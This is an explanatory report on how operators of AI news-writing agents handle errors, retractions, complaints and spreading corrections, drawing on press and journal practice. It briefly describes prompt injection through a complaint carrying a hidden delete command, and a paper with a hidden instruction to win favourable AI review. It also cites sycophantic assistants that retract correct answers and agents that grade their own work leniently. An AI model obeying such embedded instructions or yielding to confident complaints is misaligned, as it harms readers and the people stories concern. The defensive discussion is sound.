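An operator with nobody available at night can have the agent publish sensitive items only during the day. The software should not automatically add a warning to an article when somebody complains, because anyone could then cast doubt on an accurate story by submitting a complaint.

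Some correction requests will be dishonest. A company that wants to get rid of an accurate but unflattering story could send forged documents or hundreds of complaints written by AI. The person handling the request should look at the evidence and ignore the number of complaints. They should open the original source directly instead of following a link in the complaint. If the request depends on who sent it, they should confirm the sender's identity through contact details found independently. A self-interested complaint can still be correct, so the operator should reject it only if the facts don't support it.

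A complaint can also contain instructions aimed at the agent, such as a hidden command to delete the article. This attack is called prompt injection. The software that reads complaints should therefore not be able to change or delete articles on its own, except for small fixes that an ordinary program has confirmed against the saved source.

For other complaints, the agent can find the disputed passage, compare it with the source and draft a reply, but a person should make the decision. A model that misread a document once may misread it the same way again, and the research agents that Lee and colleagues tested usually judged their own work too leniently. Models can also give in too easily. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that AI assistants often apologised for correct answers when a user questioned them. Newer models have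 replaced those, but an agent with the same habit would change an accurate story if a reader complained confidently enough.

People can be defensive about their own errors too. CJR's *How Do Journos Find Time to Fight Corrections?* (2011) describes how its writer told The Bangor Daily News in Maine about several simple errors and complained on Twitter when the newspaper did not fix them. An online editor phoned to call the complaint "very unprofessional". So the person who decides on corrections should preferably not be whoever built the agent or approved the article. A hobbyist working alone may have no one else to decide, which strengthens the case for letting people appeal to an outside body.

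### What an operator should publish

Operators should publish figures on their errors, but the number of corrections means little on its own. After National Public Radio, the American broadcaster, adopted a policy of looking vigorously for mistakes in 2008, its corrections page listed nearly as many errors in one month as in the previous two years. The New York Times averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate argued that the number rose because the newspaper had started inviting readers to report errors by email and a free phone line, not because it had become sloppier. In 2023 CNET corrected more than half of its 77 AI-written articles, but only after auditing them all.

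The following invented figures show how two operators with equally accurate agents could have very different correction counts. Each correction covers one article.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Articles published in a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Articles corrected | 20 | 400 |
| Articles with errors in a random sample of 500 | 25 | 25 |
| Estimated articles with errors | 500 | 500 |
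| Estimated share of those corrected | 4 percent | 80 percent |

The sample shows that Operator A finds or admits a much smaller share of its errors than Operator B, which is why A looks 20 times as accurate when judged by corrections alone. Redazione Zero's four corrections are also hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly anyone has looked for other errors.

An operator should publish the number of items its agent produced, the size of the random sample it checked, and the number of errors it found in that sample, with serious errors counted separately. It should also publish how many error reports it received, accepted and rejected, and how many are still pending. It should record how each confirmed error was found. If readers found nearly all of them, the operator's own checks are probably not working.

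The operator should also publish the typical delay from publication to discovery and, separately, the typical delay from discovery to a public notice. A single combined figure would hide which step is slow. In the Philadelphia case, for example, 81 days passed before the police heard about the tip, and better detection could have saved up to 72 of them.

Operators who grade their own samples have a reason to be lenient. If they published the list of sampled articles with the verdict on each, outsiders could re-read some of them and check whether the operator had missed any errors.

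## Choosing between correction, retraction and removal, and writing the notice

Once someone has confirmed an error, the agent's operator can fix the text without comment, publish a correction, retract the whole item or remove it. There is no accepted rule for how operators should choose, but newspapers and scientific journals have detailed rules, and operators can adapt most of them.

The choice depends mainly on how much of the item is still valid without the false part. If no reader would understand the item differently after a change, the operator can make the change without a notice and log it. Most spelling fixes are like this, except fixes to names. The journalism school Poynter (2016) adds a brief explanation when it fixes the spelling of a name. An operator should do the same, because one wrong letter can point readers to a different person.

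A factual error calls for a correction if the item's main point is still sound. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Correction Policy* requires staff to correct factual errors even if nobody affected asks, and even in a listing for a past event. Correcting old items matters more for an agent because it may use them as background for new ones.

When the central claim or the evidence for it fails, the operator should retract the item. A practical test is whether the item would still be worth publishing with everything false or unsupported deleted. A story reporting that the town council voted 5–2 to close the library is still worth publishing if the vote was actually 6–1, but not if the council voted to keep the library open. A claim that may be true can also lose its evidence, for example if a supporting document turns out to be forged. *AI journalism mistakes*, a running list of cases at the trade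 publication Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026), reports that The New York Times attributed a quotation to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI-generated summary of his views. Deleting such a quotation might be enough in a long article about an election, but not in an article about the remark itself.

Journals separate corrections from retractions in much the same way. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) published its current *Retraction guidelines* in September 2025. Under these guidelines, unreliable findings justify a retraction whether they come from misconduct or an honest mistake, and the purpose is not to punish the authors. A small error that leaves the conclusions intact needs only a correction, according to Science Editor's summary, *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. A review of earlier studies can also be retracted if it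 depends on work that journals have since corrected or retracted. An agent's weekly roundup could become unreliable in the same way.

Some of COPE's grounds for retraction concern how an article was made. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* lists unverifiable authorship and undisclosed use of AI among them. Cheating in peer review is another. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a publisher's retraction of a biomechanics paper that contained a hidden instruction telling any AI reviewer to judge it favourably. An openly labelled agent discloses its use of AI, but its label can still be false. If an article names an editor as its reviewer but nobody read it, the operator should correct the label, have someone check the article, and retract it if it fails the checks.

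Removal is for text that does harm as long as people can read it, such as a private person's home address or a dangerous drug dose. The operator should still leave a notice at the item's URL.

When a complaint is credible but nobody can settle it quickly, journals publish an "expression of concern", which warns readers without deciding the matter. Retraction Watch reports that *Science* issued one for a well-known study of whether a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories, after the researchers found inconsistencies in their own data. The researchers say a reanalysis supports the original findings. COPE recommends such a notice if an investigation will take several months or so. For news, a day is a more sensible threshold, and an editor should look at the evidence before adding the notice.

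| What is wrong | What the operator does | Who may authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling or a broken link | Fixes it silently and logs the change | Software, if an ordinary program can confirm the fix |
| A fact, name or quotation, with the main point intact | Publishes a correction | An editor who has checked the new information |
| The central claim or the evidence for it | Retracts the item | The person with editorial responsibility |
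| Text that does harm while people can read it | Removes it and leaves a notice | The person with editorial responsibility, with legal advice if there is time |
| A serious doubt that nobody can settle within a day | Adds an "under review" notice | Any editor on duty |

An editor on duty should also be able to hide dangerous text for a few hours until the responsible person can decide.

### Who makes the decision

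At the Chronicle, whoever made the error verifies the correct information, an editor checks it again, and a section editor or someone more senior approves the correction. Only the editor in chief can approve deleting an article. If a lawyer writes or someone threatens to sue, staff must consult the editor in chief and the newspaper's lawyers before anyone replies.

An agent is poorly suited to verifying corrections of its own errors because it may repeat its original misreading, whereas a reporter can reopen a notebook or phone the source. Forkast, a news site whose reporters are AI "minds", nevertheless gives most of this work to an AI editor. Under Forkast's *Corrections Policy*, the "editor-mind" decides whether a reported error is real and whether it matters. It refers a case to the managing editor, identified only as Joseph, if the story has spread widely or the error affects someone's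 reputation or undermines the story's sourcing. Those are the right cases to refer, but their referral depends on the AI editor recognising them.

COPE gives the final decision on a retraction to the journal's editor rather than its publisher, to limit the influence of business interests, unless the editor has a conflict of interest. In May 2026, for example, three editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published their own editorial in the journal, and at least nine of its 31 references were nonexistent or wrong. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted it in November after the editors could not resolve the problems. An agent's operator is often both editor and publisher, with no one overseeing them, so outsiders can judge the operator's decision only by the published reasons.

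Authors cannot veto a retraction. In a *Statement of retraction* (2026), the editors and publisher of a medicinal chemistry journal said they could not verify an article's references. The authors admitted fundamental errors but opposed the retraction, and the journal retracted the article anyway. Likewise, an operator should not reverse a retraction decision because an agent defends its article, unless the agent produces new evidence.

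COPE sets no deadline. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that cases vary too much in how long they take to decide. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many faulty papers, called the guidance too vague and said a notice should appear within weeks of the decision. More guidance may be coming, but the US National Academies have paused publication of *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*, a report on corrections and retractions planned for presentation in November 2026. Forkast aims to correct clear errors within two hours and complex ones within 24. Those targets are realistic for short news items, but its policy has no figures on how often the site meets them.

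### When to stop the agent

A newspaper can correct one reporter's mistake while the reporter keeps working, since the next mistake will probably be a different one, but a fault in an agent may affect every item of the same kind. At RuntimeWire's October pace of about 48 articles a day, an operator who took three days to find a fault would publish about 144 more articles in that time.

The operator should stop the agent if an error is serious, its cause is unknown and it could happen again. The operator should also stop the agent if it got around a check or published something that the software should have held, because the other safeguards may not be working either. If the fault clearly affects only one kind of item, such as court reports, stopping those is enough. The operator doesn't need to stop anything if the error came from a misprint in a source document.

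Anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent, but only the person with editorial responsibility should be able to restart it. Before a restart, the operator should reproduce the error, show that the fix prevents it and search the published items for similar errors. If the cause is still unknown, the operator needs to add a check that would catch the error or have a person read that kind of item before publication.

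CNET did much of this in 2023. An outside report of serious errors in one article prompted an audit that led CNET to correct 41 of the 77 AI-written articles, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. Futurism quotes the editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, as saying that CNET would restart the paused tool once it was confident that the tool and the editing process would prevent errors. The editing process clearly needed work. CNET had said that an editor with relevant expertise reviewed every article, yet, as B&T points out, one article implied that $10,000 saved at 3 percent would earn $10,300 in a year instead of $300.

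Forkast's policy is weaker on this point. Recurring errors lead to a review in which the AI editor finds the cause and chooses the remedy. The listed remedies include extra checks and new assignments, but not a pause in publication.

### Replacing the text or keeping it

Newspapers and journals differ most in what they do with the false text. The Chronicle replaces it and adds a note, usually at the end of the story, though the note can go at the top for the worst errors. If an error undermines the entire premise, the editor in chief can have the article deleted and replaced with an explanation. Poynter puts a correction at the top whenever it concerns the headline, the opening or a central point.

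A journal keeps a retracted paper online for anyone who has built on it. The medicinal chemistry journal put a "Retracted" watermark on every page. Gómez (2026), in *La retractación de artículos científicos*, an editorial in the Colombian journal *Biomédica*, explains that keeping the paper online also preserves the history of the decision. Newspaper readers mostly want to know what happened without reading two versions.

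The two traditions also disagree about whether a correction should repeat the error. The Chronicle generally doesn't repeat it, to avoid spreading the false claim. Its standard wording for print is that a certain fact "was misstated", followed if necessary by the right information. But someone who read a false story and sees only that a company was "misidentified" may not remember which company it was. Journals can repeat the error in full. A recent *Correction* to a paper on parental alienation research reprinted a long sentence twice to change "2015" to "2015a", which is tedious but leaves no doubt about what changed.

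An agent's operator can combine the two approaches by showing readers the corrected text with a note that links to the earlier version. The source record already stores every version, so this takes almost no extra work. Forkast similarly promises to keep the original text when it makes an important correction, and to leave retracted stories in place with an explanation.

### Notices on AI-written articles

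CNET's corrections varied in quality. Its note on the compound interest article was more than 160 words long, by The Desk's count, and covered several changes, including replacing one type of interest rate with another. CNET was right to list them, but an explainer on a basic financial idea that needs so many corrections has probably failed as a whole. Retracting it and publishing a new article would have been easier for readers to follow.

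Other articles carried a note saying only that CNET had replaced phrases that were "not entirely original", according to The Verge, as cited in *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories* (Roush, 2023). Readers could not tell from the note which phrases CNET had replaced or whose work they came from.

The cases in Press Gazette's tracker vary even more. The Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because their writer had used ChatGPT during editing, which its policy prohibited, and published an explanation headed "Why Crikey retracted an article". The Guardian left a page stating only that it had removed an article "for editorial reasons". That wording could cover an invented author, a libel threat or a false central claim, and each would give readers a different reason to doubt what they had read. The notice is still better than an error page, because readers know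 the removal was deliberate.

Ars Technica gave the cause in its editor's note but left it out of the retraction notice. An operator can avoid this inconsistency by writing one explanation and using it everywhere.

### OpenAI's three withdrawals

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. Less than 24 hours later, it withdrew three of them because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction, meaning a mathematical object built for use in a proof, on which two others relied. The proofs in those two manuscripts therefore failed even if every other step was correct.

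OpenAI announced the withdrawals in a public change history and attached a notice to each of the three papers explaining the gap in the proof, so anyone who arrives at a paper directly can see why it failed. It also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, while others only clarified assumptions or updated a citation. A spokesperson said the rule was to repair a paper where possible and withdraw it otherwise, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

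That rule is sound, and it resembles the distinction newspapers make between a correction and a retraction. But three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of the error rate, because the manuscripts had been available to readers for only a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that the cascade was not surprising and that more errors would probably turn up. The spokesperson welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians, which means relying partly on other people's labour. A campaign group of professional mathematicians objected that they had never asked for the work.

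News agents can produce similar cascades when they use their own earlier articles as sources. The source record should therefore mark every claim that rests on one of the agent's own articles. When an article turns out to be wrong, the software can use those links to list every article that depends on it, directly or indirectly. An editor then has to check each one, because it may have other evidence for the same claim.

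COPE's section on batch retractions, written for organised fraud, is useful when many articles are affected. It recommends making clear in each notice that the article belongs to an affected group, and offering authors who had no part in the fraud a new review before the journal retracts their work. An operator with 200 suspect articles could similarly put an "under review" notice on all of them at once and then decide each case separately.

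### A notice for the wrong company

Suppose an agent reports that a food safety regulator has fined Tarnwick Foods €180,000, when the regulator had fined Tarnwick Farms, an unrelated company. The agent copied the amount and date correctly from the regulator's announcement but confused the names, and it added two paragraphs about past complaints against Tarnwick Foods.

The operator should retract the article, because its central claim was false, and publish a new one at a different address about Tarnwick Farms. Swapping the name and adding a correction would leave the article blaming Tarnwick Farms for another company's past. If the mistake had been one line in a list of 30 fines, a correction would have been enough.

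A weak notice might read:

> An earlier version of this article misidentified a company. We regret the error.

It does not clear Tarnwick Foods, which is the most urgent job. It also gives readers no idea how long the claim was online or whether the agent has made the same mistake elsewhere. A better notice would be:

> Retracted March 5, 4:40 p.m. This article falsely reported that the food safety regulator had fined Tarnwick Foods €180,000. The regulator fined Tarnwick Farms, an unrelated company. [Link to the new article.]
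>
> The false report was online for 31 hours. An AI agent wrote it and no person read it before publication. The agent confused the two names, and our software compared only the first word of each. Tarnwick Foods told us about the error.
>
> We have checked all 212 of this year's articles about fines and found one other wrong name, which we have corrected. [Link.] Until we have fixed the software, an editor will read every article about a fine before publication.
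>
> I am responsible for this site and I apologise to Tarnwick Foods. [Name and address.]

The first paragraph of the notice contains the essential information for readers who stop there. It names Tarnwick Foods, the company wrongly identified, because clearing it requires naming it.

The rest follows Poynter more than the Chronicle. For a major error, Poynter apologises and explains the cause, how it learned of the mistake and what it has changed. The Chronicle does not comment on causes. That suits a newspaper, where the cause is often one person's isolated mistake, but an agent's readers need to know whether the fault could affect other articles. A lawyer may worry that the explanation amounts to an admission of carelessness, although some libel laws reward prompt correction.

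The operator should take the cause from the logs, because a model asked to explain its own mistake may make up a plausible reason. Finding the cause and checking 212 articles takes time, so the operator should publish the first paragraph of the notice as soon as someone has confirmed the right company, with a line saying that it is checking similar articles. It can add the rest later, with its own date.

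### Whether an agent can apologise

In this example, the operator signs the apology to Tarnwick Foods, although the agent made the mistake and could easily have written an apology itself. MJ Rathbun apologised in its own name but did not identify anything false in its attack.

An apology usually includes a promise to behave differently, but an agent's promise means little because its operator can rewrite its instructions or delete it the next day. An agent could also apologise to a thousand people in a minute without effort or embarrassment. Worse, the first-person wording may make readers think somebody has accepted responsibility when nobody has.

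Still, public relations departments write many companies' apologies, so an apology isn't empty merely because its signer didn't write it. A prompt admission from the agent might also help the person it wronged, who could show the admission to an employer while the operator was still asleep. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on a theory of crisis communication that groups apology with compensation as a way of rebuilding trust. Denial, by contrast, can prolong the harm by delaying information that courts, regulators and the public need.

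But Popchanovska and colleagues studied responses as the media reported them, and did not verify that organisations kept their promises. A human signature doesn't guarantee a repair either, but it gives the injured person someone to hold to the promise, which an agent's signature does not. An agent can usefully admit a specific error, but the apology should come from the operator.

### Keeping the false text or taking it down

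Preserving a false article helps people who relied on it, stops an operator from quietly understating the error, and keeps evidence that the person harmed may need. Shambaugh wanted both the agent's GitHub activity and the full Ars Technica article preserved, although both had harmed him.

Other people would reasonably want the opposite. Shambaugh could answer on his own blog, but a teacher whom an agent falsely accuses of theft may have no audience, and every parent who searches for the teacher's name could find the accusation. A "retracted" label helps, but some readers will remember the accusation and forget the label, or assume the accusation was partly true.

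Journals already make exceptions for cases like this. Gómez would limit removal to exceptional situations, such as a legal obligation, a serious breach of privacy or a significant risk to public health, and would still keep the article's basic details and the reason for removal. JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions* also allows removal of defamatory articles. According to Journal Metrics, COPE's current guidelines call this "retraction with removal".

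If an agent publishes a false article about a company or a public official's work, the operator should normally keep the text readable and mark it as false. If the article falsely accuses a private person, the operator should take the text off the public page, leave a notice there and keep a complete private copy. The accused person or a court should be able to get that copy. The operator could also deposit it with an outside archive, since a private copy is easy to alter or lose.

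The notice itself can harm the person it clears. Clearing Tarnwick Foods by name was plainly right, but a page stating that a named teacher did not steal anything may be the only search result that connects the teacher with theft. Some people would want the public denial and others would want their name removed, so the operator should ask the person before publishing the notice.

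## Getting the correction to readers, copies and other AI systems

A notice on the original page reaches only people who open that page after the notice goes up. Many people who saw the false item there won't go back, and others saw it only in a downstream copy, meaning a republication, summary, search result or AI answer that repeats the item.

Most readers of a news agency see its work on other companies' sites. When the Associated Press corrects a story, it tells its clients, but each client has to update its own page. Poynter (2018) counted 149 AP corrections in the month to February 19, 2018, and found the uncorrected originals of more than half of those stories still online, on sites including CBS News and the Chicago Tribune. In July 2017, AP reported that the Ukrainian journalist Volodymyr Volovodyuk had been beaten to death. AP reported six days later that he had survived the attack.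 In March 2018, the report of his death was still up at The Seattle Times, ABC News and Fox News.

The count doesn't show what share of copies was wrong, since one client that failed to update could put a story on the list. AP's head of standards, John Daniszewski, told Poynter that AP must issue corrections promptly and that its clients must pass them on. That division of labour is fair, but it depends on hundreds of newsrooms each doing a small, tedious task.

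Later changes to an AP story don't automatically reach clients' copies because clients paste the text into their own publishing systems, where they can edit it. Poynter suggested adding a few lines of code to each story that would check a central server for corrections from AP and display a notice if there were any. An operator whose agent supplies other sites could include such code from the start, though it wouldn't help with print or with anyone who copies only the words.

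Deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. After Poynter asked about a 2013 kidnapping story based on one tweet from an unverified account, Reuters took the story down, but a Yahoo site still had it.

### The 47 newspapers

On June 25, 2026, an apparently AI-run site called The Editorial published "The Ghost Paper That Ate Alabama", a story about a media company that had bought 47 weekly newspapers, replaced their journalists with AI and closed them all. BirminghamWatch's *Another phony story. But (surprise!) some people still trust the media* (2026) reports that no such company existed. Two days after the story came out, The Shelby County Reporter, one of the supposedly closed weeklies, won a state press award for the 20th year in a row.

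The writer Ben Werdmuller cited the story in a blog post, *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*. He also quoted a retired teacher who, according to The Editorial, was printing a newsletter at home for 73 subscribers. After Damon Kiesow alerted him, Werdmuller added a correction above the original text, which he left in place. He wrote that he had relied on what appeared to be a fully AI-generated newsroom and that the story did not seem to be real.

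Anyone who opens the page sees the correction before the false story, which is good practice. But the post's headline still ends "They all died", and the summary under it repeats the claim. Search results, link previews and news feeds often show little else, so people who see the post there get only the false version. Werdmuller should have changed the headline and summary too.

The Editorial removed its story within days and left a note about "fabricated specifics not supported by sources". By July 9 the whole site was gone, including the note, which was the publisher's only admission. Posts that had repeated the story were still online.

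In *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial*, Werdmuller suggests that the site was meant to plant claims favourable to China in AI models, and that its stories about journalism were meant to attract links from trusted writers. He has no direct evidence and says he may be wrong. But an honest mistake could spread the same way, because an AI system that treats Werdmuller's blog as reliable might pick up the claim there without ever visiting The Editorial.

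### Retracted papers that people still cite

The best figures on how errors persist after correction come from science. Journals usually retract a paper about 2.4 years after publishing it, according to 文 (2026), in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, giving other researchers plenty of time to build on it. The US National Academies want to shorten the delay. They paused their report because its references contained wrong first names, as National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) explains, then released it on November 24. The report's targets, according to National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, are for editors to assess a concern within 4 weeks, publish a notice or be deciding the case within 12 weeks, and resolve most cases within 25 weeks.

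Retraction reduces citations. Jeffrey Furman and colleagues (2012), in *Governing Knowledge in the Scientific Community*, compared retracted biomedical papers with similar ones and found that yearly citations fell by about two-thirds. The remaining citations rarely mention the retraction. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction and found that only 722 (5.4 percent) acknowledged it. Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, also puts the usual figure at about 5 percent.

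### Whether AI assistants warn people

AI assistants could warn readers that a paper has been retracted, but in tests they mostly did not. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. The models had to rely on their training data, which ended at least nine months after the retractions. They identified only 19 to 29 of the papers (12 to 18 percent) as retracted, and when they did, they often gave the wrong reason for the retraction.

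Other chatbots found more of the retractions but also wrongly flagged sound papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, 50 were sound papers by Boldt, and the rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots caught fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's sound papers but only about 4.5 percent of the other authors' papers, which suggests that they relied partly on his reputation.

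In those tests the researchers asked directly about retraction, which most users would not think to do. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, instead asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to judge the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or other concerns.

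*AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem cell paper. ChatGPT-4o drew on retracted papers in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. DeepSeek's low count doesn't necessarily mean that it recognised the retractions. ChatGPT was the best at finding the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek may have used fewer retracted papers because it found fewer of them.

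In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. For each paper, they asked each tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, say whether a journal had retracted it, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for eight papers. Three tools marketed specifically for research did not do this for any paper. Each tool included between two and eight of the retracted papers in its overviews or lists without a warning.

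Fifteen papers is a small sample, and the scoring was strict enough that calling a paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. The models tested are also well behind today's, so the failure rates are probably out of date. But even a much better assistant needs a page with a clear retraction notice.

Thelwall's 2026 study suggests that clear labels help AI models identify retracted papers. A large comparison set meant to contain only sound papers accidentally included three retracted ones, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full text, the three models identified them in eight of nine attempts. The same models had missed more than 80 percent of the retracted papers whose titles had no label.

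### Sending out the news of a retraction

That label is part of *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a set of voluntary recommendations from the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American body that writes standards for publishers and libraries. CREC leaves the decision to retract to editors and covers how everyone else finds out. It doesn't cover ordinary corrections, although NISO thinks the basic data fields may suit them too.

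An operator could adapt most of it. In the case of the false report that a regulator had fined Tarnwick Foods, the article should already have a permanent address, and the retraction notice should get its own. NISO warns against giving a paper and its notice the same identifier, and against deleting a paper's record instead of updating it. An address lasts only as long as the site, as The Editorial's readers discovered, so the operator should also deposit both pages with an outside archive.

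The software then adds "RETRACTED:" to the headline. NISO requires the colon to distinguish the label from a title that happens to start with the same word, as a dental paper called "Retracted Teeth" might. The label has to appear on the screen, in the page's hidden title and in any citation a reader can download. The article and the notice link to each other, preferably at the top of the page, and a PDF gets a watermark with the date of retraction. For a correction to a headline claim, "CORRECTED:" would serve the same purpose.

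Below the label, a version history lists, in date order, events such as the article's publication, an "under review" notice and the retraction. Returning readers can see what has changed since they last read it.

Software needs the same information in a form it can read without interpreting sentences. The page's code should give the article's status, the date of the last change and the addresses of the notice and any replacement. NISO lists 23 such fields for a retracted paper, eight of them essential in every case. News sites can use schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages, which includes a property for corrections. NISO also cautions that people and machines may treat a missing tag as a sign that there is no problem. An agent should therefore give every article a status, with the date when somebody last checked it.

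NISO tells publishers to notify the databases and archives that received the original, automatically where those services can accept it. The operator's contracts with its partners should require them to display the correction notice. The software can then open each partner's copy a day later to check whether it has changed. Poynter found uncorrected AP stories by searching for them, and an agent could search every day.

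Partners should also check that a notice is genuine, because forging a retraction would be an easy way to suppress a true story. They could do this automatically if notices carried the kind of cryptographic signature an agent might use on its posts.

The people affected by the error need a message too. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to six scholars whom a retracted article had falsely cited. One of them, Sarah Richardson of Harvard, had known nothing about it. Tarnwick Foods already knows about the false fine, but a signed message would give it something to show its bank and customers. NISO also suggests telling those responsible for work that relies heavily on the retracted item, who can then decide what to do.

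The agent should post the retraction in every channel that carried the story. If it sent the story in a newsletter, it has to email the same list, because changing the website won't alter messages in people's inboxes. On social media, it should reply to the original post as well as publishing a new one, since people who find the old post later may never see the new one.

Finally, the operator asks search engines to visit the page again. Google lets site owners request this and lets anyone report a search result that no longer matches the page. AI assistants have no widely used equivalent. An assistant that searches the web may find the retraction as soon as the search index updates. A model that learned the false claim in training may keep repeating it until its developer replaces the model. Operators should not block AI companies' crawlers after an error, because that could keep out the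 retraction while the companies still hold the false version.

An operator can check whether the correction has reached the main AI assistants by asking each one whether the regulator fined Tarnwick Foods, and can report any wrong answers. Testing one assistant is not enough, because assistants choose sources differently. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT's answers picked up news-like sites of unknown origin, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

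An agent could do most of this work once the responsible person has recorded a decision:

| Task | What software can do | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Label, links and watermark | Add them everywhere at once | Decide the status and approve the reason |
| Status fields and version history | Fill them in from the source record | Make sure they reveal nothing private |
| Partners and archives | Send the notice and check each copy | Call those that have not acted |
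| Work that relied on the article | Search for links and quotations | Judge whether the error matters there |
| People harmed | Find out who they are from the article | Write to them |

The software should not send anything based only on its own suspicion. A mistaken retraction would go out through the same channels and could do as much damage as the original error.

### What a correction does to belief

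Some people who read and understand a correction keep using the false information. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. When asked about the fire afterwards, many still mentioned the paint and gas, even though they remembered the correction. They did so less often when the messages offered another cause, such as arson.

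Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections removed most of the influence of false information, leaving a small effect that was only just statistically significant. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error, and less well after a delay or when people had met the false claim several times. These findings favour a quick correction from the site that made the mistake, and are a reason to worry about agents that repeat their own stories across many channels.

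Newspapers and journals disagree on whether a correction should repeat the error. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2017), in *Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation*, found that people relied less on a false claim when the retraction reminded them of it. This supports stating the false claim once, clearly marked as false, with the correct information beside it.

Freitag, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Corrections Dilemma* that when news organisations corrected their own errors, people's beliefs became more accurate but their trust in the organisation fell. This loss of trust may be reasonable, since those readers have learned that the organisation got something wrong. But operators who stay quiet avoid it, at least until somebody else exposes the error, so goodwill alone is a weak basis for a corrections policy.

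The bigger limit is how few people a correction reaches. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people read a false article, and the correction reaches 2,000 of them and fully persuades 80 percent of those. That corrects 1,600 people and leaves 8,400 misled. A check that stopped just 16 percent of such articles before publication would have prevented as much false belief. A correction would have to reach most of the original readers to match even a mediocre check, which is another reason to have a person check accusations and health claims before publication.

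The timing of a correction also affects what people remember. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2021) tagged headlines as "true" or "false" before, during or after people read them. A week later, tags shown after reading reduced mistakes about the headlines by about 25 percent, compared with 9 percent for tags shown during reading and 6 percent for tags shown before.

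The correction notice belongs in the headline and at the top of the article, because many new readers never reach the end. A short marker beside the corrected sentence would remind them when they get there. People who have already read the false version stand to gain the most from a correction but are the least likely to open the page again, so the operator has to send it to them.

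## Complaints, right of reply and outside judgment

An operator issues a correction only after accepting that something was wrong. If it refuses, the person harmed needs someone else to judge the dispute. For newspapers, the judge is often a press council, and Britain has two rival ones. Most major newspaper and magazine groups set up, fund and obey the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), according to Oxford University Press, publisher of the journalism law textbook *McNae's*. Impress is smaller, with about 200 publications, including the magazine *Prospect*. Both regulate their members by contract.

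### From a complaint to a ruling

Suppose an IPSO member had published the false report that a regulator fined Tarnwick Foods. Under IPSO's *Our complaints process*, anyone may complain about a significant inaccuracy, so both the company and its customers could complain. IPSO normally accepts complaints about privacy, harassment or discrimination only from people directly affected or groups that represent them. A complaint has to arrive within four months of publication, or within 12 months if the article is still online and IPSO can investigate fairly.

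IPSO's staff first check whether the complaint describes a possible breach of the Editors' Code, the rules that members agree to follow. They then normally give the newspaper and the complainant up to 28 days to settle. If that fails, a complaints officer questions both sides and may try to mediate. The Complaints Committee then decides the case in writing, using only material that both sides have seen. If it upholds the complaint, it can require the newspaper to publish a correction or an adjudication, which is a ruling against the newspaper. The committee chooses the wording, size and position. Either side can then ask for an independent review, but only of whether the process was flawed.

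The service is free. Rulings usually take three to six months, according to IPSO's *Complaints FAQs*. The committee cannot award compensation, but a separate arbitration scheme can award up to £60,000.

Impress also sends people to the publisher first, and they can return to Impress after 21 days if the publisher has not resolved the complaint, according to ICO's *Complaining to the Independent Monitor for the Press (IMPRESS)*. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), an Impress member, promises to acknowledge complaints within seven days and normally decides them within 21.

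These procedures fit a newspaper better than an agent. Someone who learns from an AI assistant about a false story 14 months after its publication is too late to complain to IPSO. IPSO's *Regulations* (2024) also exclude online material that its members do not control, so a ruling would not cover most downstream copies.

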